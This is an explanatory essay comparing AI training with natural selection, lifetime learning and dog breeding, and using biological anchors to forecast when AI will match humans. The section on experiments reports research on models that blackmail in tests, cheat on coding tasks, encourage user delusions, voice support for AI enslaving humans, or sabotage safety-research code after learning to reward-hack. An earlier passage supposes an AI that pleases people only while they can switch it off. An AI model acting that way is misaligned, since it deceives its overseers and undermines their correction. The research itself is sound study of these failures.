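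Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pre-training puts the knowledge in directly. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that pre-training picks up facts and at the same time builds the circuits with which a model reasons and learns in context. He suspects that the facts get in the way, and would like researchers to find a way to remove some of them while keeping what he calls the cognitive core. That core would be closer to what evolution supplies, though judging by the zebra example, evolution can also supply some quite specific abilities.

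Patel also compared how much a model stores per token from its training text and from its input. Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, it has about 0.07 bits of storage for each training token. When the model processes its input, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of temporary data per token, around 35 million times as much. These figures measure space, not knowledge, and the temporary data may be full of repetition. They still fit Karpathy's description of training as leaving a "hazy recollection" of what the model read, while text in the context is directly available to it.

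The table compares natural selection with the AI process that each matching puts in or near its place.

| Process | What it changes | What sets the criterion | What one step has to go on | What persists | Does the result go on learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection, for comparison | How common gene variants are in a population | Survival and reproduction | How many young each animal left, but nothing it learned | Genes | Yes, each brain does so for a lifetime |
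| Gradient descent (Buckman) | A network's weights | The measure of error or the reward | A slope for every weight | The weights | In context only |
| Engineers designing the training code (Byrnes) | Code | What the engineers want, and their grasp of why it works | A few bits from an automated trial, or much more if an engineer studies the run | The code | Yes, during training and perhaps in use |
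| Machine-learning research as a whole (Pope) | Network designs and training methods | Test results, cost and reputation | Other people's results, explanations and code | Published methods, software and what researchers remember | Yes, through training |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning together (Amodei) | A network's weights | Prediction error, then scores for answers and actions | A correction for each token, then often one score for a long attempt | The weights | In context, over as many as a million tokens |
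| Pre-training alone (Karpathy) | A network's weights | How well the model predicts human writing | A correction for each token, with storage for about 0.07 bits of it | The weights | In context, and then through reinforcement learning |

Three of the matchings concern the same physical event, a change in a network's weights. Their proponents could agree on every fact about training and still disagree about its biological counterpart, because they give different features more importance. Buckman emphasises that training is slow and needs a lot of data, while Karpathy emphasises that it supplies a starting point. In reinforcement learning, if a model spends 50,000 tokens on a problem and the score is only pass or fail, the whole attempt yields at most one bit of information. In this respect, reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more than pre-training does, even though it comes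 later and starts from a network that has already learned a great deal.

### Evolutionary search since 2025

Developers have also begun to use search methods modelled on evolution in work on large language models. These methods operate at different levels, so they don't settle which part of AI development corresponds to evolution.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches among computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and a database keeps promising versions for further changes. The language models' weights stay fixed. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one piece of the code used to train its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. Here the search changed the training code, which Byrnes compares to the genome.

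However, its mutations are far from blind, because a language model that suggests a change to a program draws on everything it has learned about programming. The search therefore doesn't depend only on the few bits of information that come from choosing among the results. Byrnes's limit still holds for selection, but an informed source of variants can supply much of the remaining information, as a human engineer does. The search produces ordinary code that engineers can read, as Byrnes expected of a search that works within a human design.

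The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in the same month, searches among versions of a coding assistant. The assistant consists of a fixed language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. It rewrites this code, and an archive keeps earlier versions, any of which can become the parent of a new one. Its score on a test of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. The search changes a lineage of programs without training any network.

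Evolution strategies, by contrast, change the weights. Xin Qiu and colleagues used one in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) to adjust pre-trained language models with billions of weights. In each round, they scored 30 randomly altered copies of a model on a task and used the scores to estimate a gradient, as Miconi's outer loop did. On a number puzzle, the method did better than standard reinforcement learning.

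An evolution strategy therefore takes over gradient descent's role. In the 2026 version of their paper, Midler and Pan Vazquez note that a network improved only by selection on its weights corresponds to an animal whose brain connections are frozen. Just 30 scores a round were enough to guide changes to billions of weights, probably because the model had already gained most of the needed abilities in pre-training and the search only had to bring them out.

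Byrnes wrote in 2021 that people had invented every learning algorithm his readers had ever heard of. The most serious challenge to Byrnes is *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They let a population of agents play many games and used gradients to search for the rule by which the agents should learn. The rule, itself a neural network, did better than human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also did well on games that were not used in the search.

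This outer loop calculated from short stretches of learning how a change in the rule would have affected the agents' later performance. That gave it far more information than a loop that only picks winners using a single score for each agent at the end of its learning. People still designed the agents and decided what kind of output the rule should give, and games are a long way from general intelligence. But the search supplied the central part of a learning algorithm in a form that is hard to read, which Byrnes had thought unlikely to work well.

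### One matching or several?

One commenter on Byrnes's post thought evolution was a good analogy for how an AI could end up with the wrong goals, but a bad one for how people will build AGI. The commenter wanted to know what the analogy was for before arguing about whether it was good. Byrnes answered that his post was about how people will build AGI, so the two probably disagreed less than it seemed.

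Three processes in AI development each resemble evolution in some respects, but none matches it completely. Natural selection produced a learner without understanding it, gained very little information from each life, and discarded what each animal had learned. Gradient descent produced in-context learning without anyone designing it, but it computes a gradient for every weight and keeps what it learns. Researchers design the learning process, but they can look ahead and explain their reasons to one another. Reinforcement learning often has little more than a score to learn from, but it starts from a network that already contains a lot of knowledge.

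For some questions, one matching is clearly better than another. If we want to know whether engineers will understand how an AI learns, we should ask who or what designed the learning algorithm, as Byrnes does. For current language models the answer is mixed, because people wrote gradient descent, and gradient descent produced in-context learning. The choice of matching also affects what we can infer from human evolution about an AI's goals, and whether a forecast should compare training with a human childhood or with the whole history of life.

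No matching fully explains why models need so much data. If training is like a childhood, a model that needs trillions of tokens is a very poor learner. Matching training with evolution makes the amount less surprising, because a child's ancestors also had a great deal of experience. But the child inherits only about 750 megabytes of genome, much of which has nothing to do with the brain, so the inheritance must be mostly a good way of learning. It is still unclear why gradient descent needs so much text to produce something comparable. Amodei called this a genuine puzzle, though he guessed that it probably doesn't matter for progress.

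A matching can also be wrong for the purpose. Suppose a company thinks in-context learning is like human learning, and so expects a model to improve at a job over its first six months, as a new employee would. If the weights stay fixed and nobody saves the model's notes, the model will start each day with the same abilities it had on the first.

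## Does human disregard for genetic fitness show that trained AIs will pursue unintended goals?

In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why natural selection had produced people who care so little about genetic fitness. He and Soares now use the same fact as a warning about AI. The fullest version of their argument is in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

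### The argument and its two conclusions

The argument opposes a natural thought, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes: if developers keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way, they will end up with friendly AIs. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Natural selection favoured gene variants according to how well they spread.
2. The people it produced care about other things, such as tasty food, sex, friendship and children, which used to go along with spreading genes.
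3. Technology later let people have more of these things without spreading their genes, and they took the opportunity.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the way that matters here. Both adjust the inside of a system until its outward behaviour scores well, without directly choosing what the system wants.
5. So an AI trained to be friendly will want things that went along with friendly behaviour during training. Once it has enough power, it will pursue them in ways its developers never intended.

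Yudkowsky and Soares defend the second step in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sperm banks pay their donors, although a man who wanted above all to spread his genes would gladly pay to donate. Most tyrants did not use their power to father thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's body with other molecules, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect nearly all parents would eventually accept it, which suggests that parents want healthy children and care little about DNA. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether you would agree to die if something made from your atoms then spread your genes as effectively as those atoms could.

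People draw two conclusions from human disregard for genetic fitness. The weak one is that selecting for something can produce a creature that doesn't want it. One example is enough to establish this, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post that rejects almost everything else in the argument, accepts it. The strong conclusion is that AIs will very probably want something other than what their developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*).

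One species can't show that an outcome is very probable. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also argue that many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely in training, and that most of those goals would have terrible results if a powerful AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that one could say the same of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Most possible motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, but people don't suspect poison without some evidence of a plot.

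The comparison is a little unfair, because we know a lot about why people share food and don't have such long experience with AIs. Still, a count of possible goals is no use without an estimate of how likely training is to produce each one, and that estimate depends heavily on which biological process training resembles.

### What genes can reach

People learn to like ice cream rather than inheriting a specific taste for it. When a child eats some, the taste sets off a reward signal in her brain, and her brain changes so that she wants more. Pope argued in 2022 that human values in general arise this way. Natural selection shaped how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and people's values then form through learning during their lives. He argued that once you know how a person's brain learns, what rewards it and what she has experienced, knowing about evolution gives you no further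 information about her values.

Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the network directly. Pope therefore compared AI training with lifetime learning, which changes the brain directly. He also thought lifetime learning offers better evidence, since billions of people have each acquired values, while humans evolved only once and long ago. In his thinking about AI goals, he gave lifetime learning about 60% of the weight, evolution about 4%, and the rest to other sources such as economics and machine learning. He later said that he had moved a lot of weight to results from machine learning.

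Pope also argued that selection could not have favoured people who valued genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it and so didn't differ in how much they valued it. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that the genome would have had to supply a built-in model of DNA and of whatever helps it spread, because early humans could not learn about these things from what they saw or heard. A language model is better placed to learn the intended values, since the ideas of honesty and kindness appear millions of times in its pre-training data, before developers try to make it honest and kind.

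*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that a training run produces one particular AI, whereas evolution produces a general type of body and brain, from which each individual develops. It may be impossible to write a genome whose carriers will all grow up wanting one abstract thing, whatever their surroundings. If so, evolution's failure to do this is very weak evidence about training. That failure would be a good reason not to rely on the training code and its settings alone to give an AI the right goals, but no developer does that.

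Barnett and colleagues use the same difference to argue that you largely do get what you train for. They say you can reliably predict that someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will condemn it too. This is a fair example of how well upbringing can predict values, but it is weaker evidence that upbringing predicts conduct. In medieval Europe, where the Church forbade interest, merchants wrote contracts that hid it inside currency exchanges.

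Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection shapes a genome and that gradient descent shapes every weight. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that this makes human-like kindness less likely in an AI. Our ancestors did better if others took them for good friends. The genome has no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so the compact solution was a brain that really cares about its friends. An AI's weights have far more room and can store a huge number of separate conversational habits. An AI could therefore learn to talk like a friend in every situation it meets in training without caring about anyone. They compare this to predicting what a drunk person will say, which doesn't require being drunk.

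Their guess about the models of 2024 is consistent with this. They describe Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and can take only about 500 sequential steps per token, as an enormous collection of fairly shallow memorised patterns, though they found this description harder to defend for the models of 2025. Unlike the condom argument, which assumes that gradient descent is like natural selection, the friendship argument assumes that the two differ. It also depends on a claim about the inside of trained networks that researchers can test.

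The strength of Pope's objection also depends on how much of human motivation is learned. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked readers of the forum LessWrong how the two processes compare. Byrnes answered that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, but said that another school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives lifetime learning a smaller role. He placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school. If genes set many of our motives fairly directly, lifetime learning intervenes less between selection and human goals than Pope supposes.

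Pope accepts that people shaped by lifetime learning don't always pursue reward. Suppose pressing a button would flood your brain with reward but kill a member of your family. Most people wouldn't press it, because they have learned to love their family. Pope counts this as a kind of inner misalignment, since they don't pursue the reward that shaped them. He finds it much less alarming than the case from evolution, because what they do pursue closely resembles what they found rewarding in the past.

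Pope also objects that no individual human went through both the ancestral and the modern environment. In the usual analogy, evolution trained humans in Africa and then released them into the modern world, where they stopped doing what it had trained them to do. But a forager of 50,000 years ago learned her values from different experiences than a child in a modern city does. Pope compares the two to networks trained with the same code on different data. The child likes ice cream because it was among her experiences, and this doesn't show how the forager would have behaved if she had been moved to the modern world after learning her values.

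We would have to follow one person to see what one trained mind does in new conditions. Many women who took the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up without it. The pill gave them a new way to get what they already wanted, without making them dislike children, and many had smaller families as a result. Contraception is therefore less vulnerable to Pope's objection than ice cream is, because people with settled values adopted a new technology that lowered their genetic fitness. The result was still consistent with the women's own values.

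### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, disputed the first step of the argument in 2023. England's peppered moths were mostly pale until soot blackened the industrial cities. Dark moths then became common because they were harder for birds to see, and the pale ones came back when the air cleared. Sotala thinks the moths were selected for these wing colours, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favoured each one.

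He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths and lets the paler ones breed. Of the two gene variants for colour, the pale one goes from 120 copies to 5,400 in the next generation, a fitness of 45. The dark one goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. These fitness values measure how much the breeder favoured pale moths, but it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness.

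Sotala argues that people have mostly kept the motives that selection gave them. They want sex, want children and want to protect children, though they also want much else that can compete with these desires. He denies that contraception broke a previously reliable link between having sex and raising children. Some foraging peoples killed or abandoned newborns when they could not feed or carry another child, and one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded this in 54 of 141 births. The number of children people raise has long depended on circumstances. In a 2022 survey that he cites, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78% had children or wanted them. Since developers can reward an AI for the same thing throughout its training, Sotala expects its goals to persist at least as well as ours.

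Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, accepted most of these facts but rejected the conclusion. He argued that dark wings spread in sooty cities because they helped moths survive and reproduce, so reproduction explains each change of direction better than any single colour does. What earns reward can also change during reinforcement learning. When AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, trained against versions of itself, a trick that beat weak opponents earned reward only until those opponents learned to answer it. Sotala replied that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas selection can favour bacteria that make a poison and later favour those that don't, which is more like rewarding a program for winning and then for losing. Gao answered that which positions win depends on the opponent, just as successful reproduction depends on the surroundings.

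Gao thinks the argument needs only motives that stay the same while their results change, not a fixed target. For most of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, because nobody knew how. Then, over a few generations, people wiped out smallpox. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death had been there all along, though an observer might have thought that a new motive had appeared. An AI might likewise please people because they can switch it off if it doesn't. If it later reaches a position where they can't, the same motive could lead it to do something terrible.

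Sotala and Gao agree about most of the biology but differ over what to compare it with. If a developer wants particular behaviour, such as polite and accurate answers, the closest match is a trait that selection favoured, and people have kept many of those traits. But a developer who rewards polite answers usually has a further aim, such as making the user better off. That aim corresponds to genetic fitness, and rewarding the behaviour doesn't guarantee it.

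### Did evolution do so badly?

Some writers think evolution aligned brains with genes rather well. Jacob Cannell, who has written about brains and machine learning, points to the enormous success of *Homo sapiens* as a species. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has questioned whether humans have abandoned natural selection. Most people still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets, which would be a great success by the standards of natural selection.

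*The Evolution Argument Sucks* defends a similar view based on what a gene is. Selection favours inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal that filled its cells with spare copies of its DNA would have no more offspring, so selection wouldn't favour it. Parents who would accept children without DNA, as long as those children were like them, may therefore still want roughly what selection favours. Stronger reproductive urges might not have led to more people, because they could have left less time for the inventions and communities that allowed the population to grow so large.

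That last suggestion is hard to test. A commenter on the post objected that we can at least measure births, and that people do far better than chance at reproducing but far worse than they could. In most countries, women now have fewer than the 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady. In their supplement on children for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the gap will widen as technology offers more ways to satisfy human desires without reproduction. If an AI cared about kindness only in the way people care about genetic fitness, they expect it would invent things that are to kindness what birth control is to fitness.

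The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller agrees that surviving animals mostly want what is good for their genes, but he does not find this very reassuring. As in Ackley and Littman's simulated world, only selection corrects brains that find the wrong things rewarding. In nature, selection did this over more than 500 million years by killing the animals that had such brains, and most species died out as well. Today's animals descend from those whose rewards happened to work. A developer who hoped to copy this method would have to survive a great many failures.

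### Breeding dogs

A critic of the book has proposed selective breeding as a better analogy for training. Unlike natural selection, which had no plan, dog breeders choose both the trait they want and the conditions in which the animals grow up. Developers likewise choose the training text, the tasks and the behaviour they reward. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Dogs of many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

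Gradient descent should give developers more control than breeders have, because a breeder must wait for a useful mutation or a lucky combination of genes. Developers also have an advantage over parents because they can decide what to reward, while a child's brain may reward cruelty or cheating even if her parents disapprove.

But breeding has unintended results too. Breeders who wanted flat faces produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, much as selection for longer bills can lengthen toes. Dogs also live among people who feed them, train them and decide which of them will breed, so we can't infer from their good behaviour what they would do if they were cleverer than their owners. The same critic imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with gentler, more playful owners. Such dogs would do this despite having kept the motive that breeders gave them.

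Developers, like breeders, can correct their mistakes as they go. Barnett and colleagues think this is how AI will become safe, because chatbots became much easier to control as OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. They expect a long middle stage in which AIs are about as powerful as Microsoft, too powerful for anyone to just switch off but unable to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the methods must work the first time on an AI that can resist correction, because a failure then would be fatal. The dog example can't settle this disagreement, because no breed has ever been able to resist correction.

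### A designer who goes away

Byrnes rejects natural selection as an analogy for AI training, but he still worries about AI goals. In a 2025 story, he replaces evolution with Ev, an engineer and minor goddess who is clever but not all-knowing.

Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to spread their genes well. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives. Injury is painful, so they learn to avoid it, and sweet food is rewarding when they are hungry. She tests her design in Africa, adjusts it and finds that it works. Then she leaves and doesn't check on them again until 2025.

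Ev wrote every one of the drives herself, but she is still surprised by some of the results. Many of the drives work as she designed them, since people still eat when hungry and avoid pain. But the drive that made people explore their surroundings now keeps some of them indoors playing video games. Others have invented ice cream and hormonal contraception. People who dislike the appetite she gave them take a drug to reduce it. Some care deeply about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo.

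In this story, Ev stands for the programmers, lifetime learning stands for training, and adults stand for trained AIs that keep learning. Pope's objection about genes therefore doesn't apply. Byrnes attributes the surprises to people's ability to think of new ideas, keep the good ones and build on them. People used this ability to change their world, which gave them options that Ev had never tested. He expects the same of an AI that can do open-ended research by itself.

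Byrnes doesn't say whether Ev should be pleased. She is a fictional character, and several different final aims could have led her to the same design. If people replaced their DNA with a better molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on her aim. The story therefore supports predicting that the outcome will be surprising, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will be disastrous.

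Ev could also have done better. Real programmers can test an AI in many simulated situations, study its network and watch it while it works, whereas Ev stayed away for 100,000 years. Byrnes agrees that supervision would make a big difference, but he doubts that testing beforehand can give high confidence, since the AI will later have ideas that no tester thought of. Others reply that goals can cover things one doesn't know how to do. Most people, for example, have no idea how to make a super-plague but are firmly against making one. If developers can give an AI such an attitude, it will already apply to inventions that nobody has made yet.

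The 100,000 years in Ev's story also involve cultural transmission, a level of optimisation that the rest of the story leaves out. People got from the savannah to video games over many generations, each starting from what the last had worked out, so much of what surprises Ev is the product of this process. The story is therefore a closer match for many AIs that learn from one another over a long period, or for one AI that keeps everything it learns, than for a chatbot whose weights stay fixed after training.

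### What each comparison predicts

The table shows what an AI would come to want according to each comparison, and when its goals would differ from those of its developers.

| Training is like | What the AI would want | When its goals would part from the developers' |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection, as a warning (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Things that went along with reward in training, hard to predict and probably strange | When it gains new options, especially its own technology |
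| Natural selection, as a success (Cannell, Grace) | Roughly the intended thing, mixed with other desires | Gradually, and only in part |
| One person's learning (Pope, Barnett and colleagues) | Things much like those that training rewarded or taught, but not reward itself | When the training examples taught the wrong lesson |
| The breeding of dogs | Whatever suited the conditions and the standard that the developers chose | When it meets conditions that the developers never selected for |
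| Ev's design of drives and learning (Byrnes) | Things that grow out of its drives as it learns | After a long period of learning without close supervision |

The weak conclusion holds in every row, because no row describes a system that reliably pursues exactly what its training rewarded. The strong conclusion follows only from the first row, and only if most of the goals an AI might pick up are bad for people. Researchers can investigate the possibility in the third row by checking whether existing models learn a wider lesson from their examples than the developers meant to teach.

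### Experiments on trained models

Yudkowsky and Soares also offer evidence from real AI systems. Their list, which Barnett and colleagues reproduce, includes an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases fit a theory of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all very human, and that most conversations with chatbots contain none of these. We also can't determine what caused the incidents from a list of them. That takes an experiment that changes one part of the training and keeps the rest the same.

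Jan Betley and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that favoured AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The broad change didn't appear when the team trained on similar insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class.

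This result counts against part of the friendship argument. If a network's good behaviour were only a collection of many separate habits, training it on bad code should not have changed its opinions about world government. A few thousand examples apparently shifted something more general, closer to a character. That is alarming in one way, since nobody asked for the hostile opinions. But it also means that gradient descent can produce a general disposition, possibly a kind one, even though it has room to store separate habits.

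Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using coding tasks from the company's reinforcement learning. They first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, such as ending a test program early so that it reported success. They then rewarded the model on tasks where these tricks worked. At about the point it learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks where it acted on its own.

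Both teams set up their experiments so that the models could learn the bad lesson, so the 20% and 12% figures don't estimate how often normal training goes wrong. The experiments also measured what the models said and did over short stretches, which may not reflect a lasting goal. They do support the weak conclusion without relying on the evolutionary analogy, since developers rewarded one thing and got others as well. The result of Anthropic's safety training matches the book's worry especially closely, because good behaviour in one setting didn't carry over to another.

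Anthropic's team then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, and rewarded it exactly as before. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A child who learns to bluff at poker doesn't usually become a liar, because she knows that bluffing is part of the game. Natural selection has no equivalent of telling the learner what the reward is for. On this point, the comparison with a person's upbringing predicts the result better than the comparison with evolution, and it gives developers something to try.

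## Does human history tell us when AI will match humans and how suddenly?

Human history is also evidence about when AI will match humans. If we knew how much computation it took to produce a human mind, we could estimate when AI developers will be able to afford as much. But the total depends on whether we count one person's learning or all of evolution.

### One lifetime or all of evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how many operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications) it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford them.

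Cotra's lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain does while growing up. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes calculates that if a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, it does $10^{24}$ over 30 years, or about $10^9$ seconds. Cotra's median was much higher, at about $10^{28}$, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. This was partly because machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a low figure implied a good chance that a system like AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft, would already be transformative.

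The evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm with some 300 neurons. If neurons first appeared 600 million years ago, evolution has had about $2 \times 10^{16}$ seconds of brain activity to count. At 5,000 operations a second for each animal, the total is about $10^{41}$ operations, which is her median estimate.

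The two medians are therefore 13 powers of ten apart. The gap is 17 powers of ten only if we compare the evolution anchor with the unadjusted lifetime figure of $10^{24}$.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Another 65% went to estimates that start from the brain's computing speed but base the amount of training on experience with neural networks. Their medians range from about $10^{32}$ to $10^{37}$, depending mainly on how long it takes to find out whether a change to the system has helped. This may take anywhere from an instant, for a guess at the next word, to years, for a plan to run a company.

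Another 10% went to a genome anchor, which combines two levels. It assumes a model with as many weights as the human genome has bytes, feedback as slow as that from a human life, and gradient descent in place of natural selection. The last 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were too low. The combined forecast gave roughly even odds of transformative AI by 2050.

### What the largest training runs have passed

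Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model, took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, more than the unadjusted lifetime figure. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or 500 times the unadjusted lifetime figure. Even if a brain does $10^{17}$ operations a second, near the top of the range of estimates Cotra relied on, training Grok 4 took more computation than a brain does in a human lifetime. But it took only a twentieth of Cotra's lifetime median and less than a trillionth of her evolution median.

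Companies rarely publish these figures, and the largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger. If the largest runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, as they did up to 2024, they would now use a few times $10^{27}$ operations, which is still less than $10^{28}$.

However, Cotra's medians are for the methods of 2020, and later methods achieve more with each operation. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that the computation needed would halve every three and a half years. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues found that it had been halving about every eight months for language models. Over five years, Cotra's rate makes each operation about 2.7 times as useful, while Ho's makes it about 180 times as useful. Grok 4's training is therefore equivalent to $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations in 2020 at Cotra's rate, which is below the lifetime median, or $9 \times 10^{28}$ at Ho's, which is well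 above it. Ho's rate describes progress at predicting text, which may differ from progress towards human-level AI.

PaLM shows that a human lifetime's worth of computation doesn't produce a human-level mind with every learning algorithm. It must be enough for some algorithm, because the brain uses no more than that. If a training run of $10^{29}$ operations produced an AI that could do everything people can, that still wouldn't settle which biological process training resembles, and the training might have little in common with a childhood.

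Byrnes, who compares the work of engineers to evolution, has guessed that they would need 10 to 100 full training runs to find settings that work. That is $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ operations by the unadjusted figure. The largest training runs have used more than this too, though not with the brain-like algorithm he had in mind.

Some people use the evolution anchor as an upper limit on the computation needed to match humans, because engineers should be able to do at least as well as a blind search. But Cotra's total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment that animals evolved in, including weather, food and rivals. She thought this would probably be less than the computation for the brains, but was less sure of it.

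There is also a selection effect, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have analysed. Suppose evolution produces intelligent life on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Anyone who asks how hard it was must live on one of those planets, so they will always find that evolution succeeded. The computation done on Earth could then be far less than a blind search would usually need. Shulman and Bostrom point out that complex learning and memory evolved separately in several lineages, such as those of crows and octopuses, which is harder to explain by this effect. That evidence doesn't cover the last step to human intelligence.

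Scott Alexander looked back at Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks its oddest premises held up, since progress did come from computation and researchers could measure improvements in methods as multiples of computation. But he thinks the date it forecast was too late. A 2023 version by Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which made the forecast earlier. A reply to Alexander, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

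The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs to Cotra's model and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that forecasters start from a date they find plausible and then look for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. But the biological anchors span 13 powers of ten, so the date depends largely on how a forecaster weights them.

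### A hundred thousand years of reading

Language models need far more text than children do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many. Reading them without stopping, at three or four words a second, would take a person about 100,000 years.

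But training the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 took only about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, six times the unadjusted lifetime figure. The model does about 500 times less computation than a brain per second of reading, but its training text would take some 3,000 times as long to read as a person takes to grow up. A lifetime of computation is therefore very different from a lifetime of experience, and Cotra's lifetime anchor measures only computation.

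Children also see and touch things. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, has estimated that about $10^{14}$ bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years, which is more than the text in Llama 3's training data. However, children born blind also learn to talk without reading trillions of words, so sight can't be the main explanation.

If pre-training does some of what evolution did for humans, as Amodei suggests, we should also count the experience of a child's ancestors. Llama 3's training text contains about as much language as 110,000 children hear. At 25 years per generation, a line of 110,000 ancestors goes back almost three million years, to around the time of the first known stone tools.

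Most of those ancestors probably had no language like ours, and nothing any of them heard went into their genes. So despite the apparent match, we can't work out how much of a lineage's experience a newborn inherits by adding up that experience, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

The choice of level changes what the gap means for a forecast. If pre-training corresponds to childhood, matching people may require a much better learning algorithm. If it corresponds partly to evolution, a developer can do it once and then copy the trained model any number of times. In that case, we should compare how much data people and trained models need to learn something new.

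Google made a comparison of this kind in 2024 with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears online. Gemini 1.5 Pro read a grammar book, a word list and some 400 translated sentences, then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Later researchers found that models benefited mostly from the example sentences and little from the grammar explanations. On this task, the enormous gap between the amounts of data that models and people need almost disappeared, although the model would lose the ability once the book was no longer in its context.

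### Pope's arithmetic

Humans pulled ahead of other animals quickly, and Soares took this as a sign that a general learner can suddenly outpace the process that built it. Pope's explanation for the speed depends instead on how much of what one generation learns reaches the next.

Pope estimates that a person's brain updates twice a second, which comes to about 1.26 billion updates in a 20-year generation, the time natural selection takes to make one step. He argues that in most species all of this learning is lost at death, but humans pass some of it on through culture. If one part in 10,000 lasts, culture preserves the equivalent of 126,000 updates for each step of selection, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

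We can write the calculation as

$$R = u \times T \times k \times q$$

where $u$ is the number of brain updates per second, $T$ is the length of a generation in seconds, $k$ is the share of learning that lasts, and $q$ is how much one brain update is worth compared with one generation of selection. Pope sets $q$ to 1 and thinks the true value is probably higher. The table changes one assumption at a time.

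| Change to Pope's assumptions | How many times faster culture is |
|---|---|
| None | 126,000 |
| Generations last 30 years | 189,000 |
| The brain makes one update a minute | 1,050 |
| One part in a million lasts | 1,260 |
| One part in a billion lasts | 1.3 |
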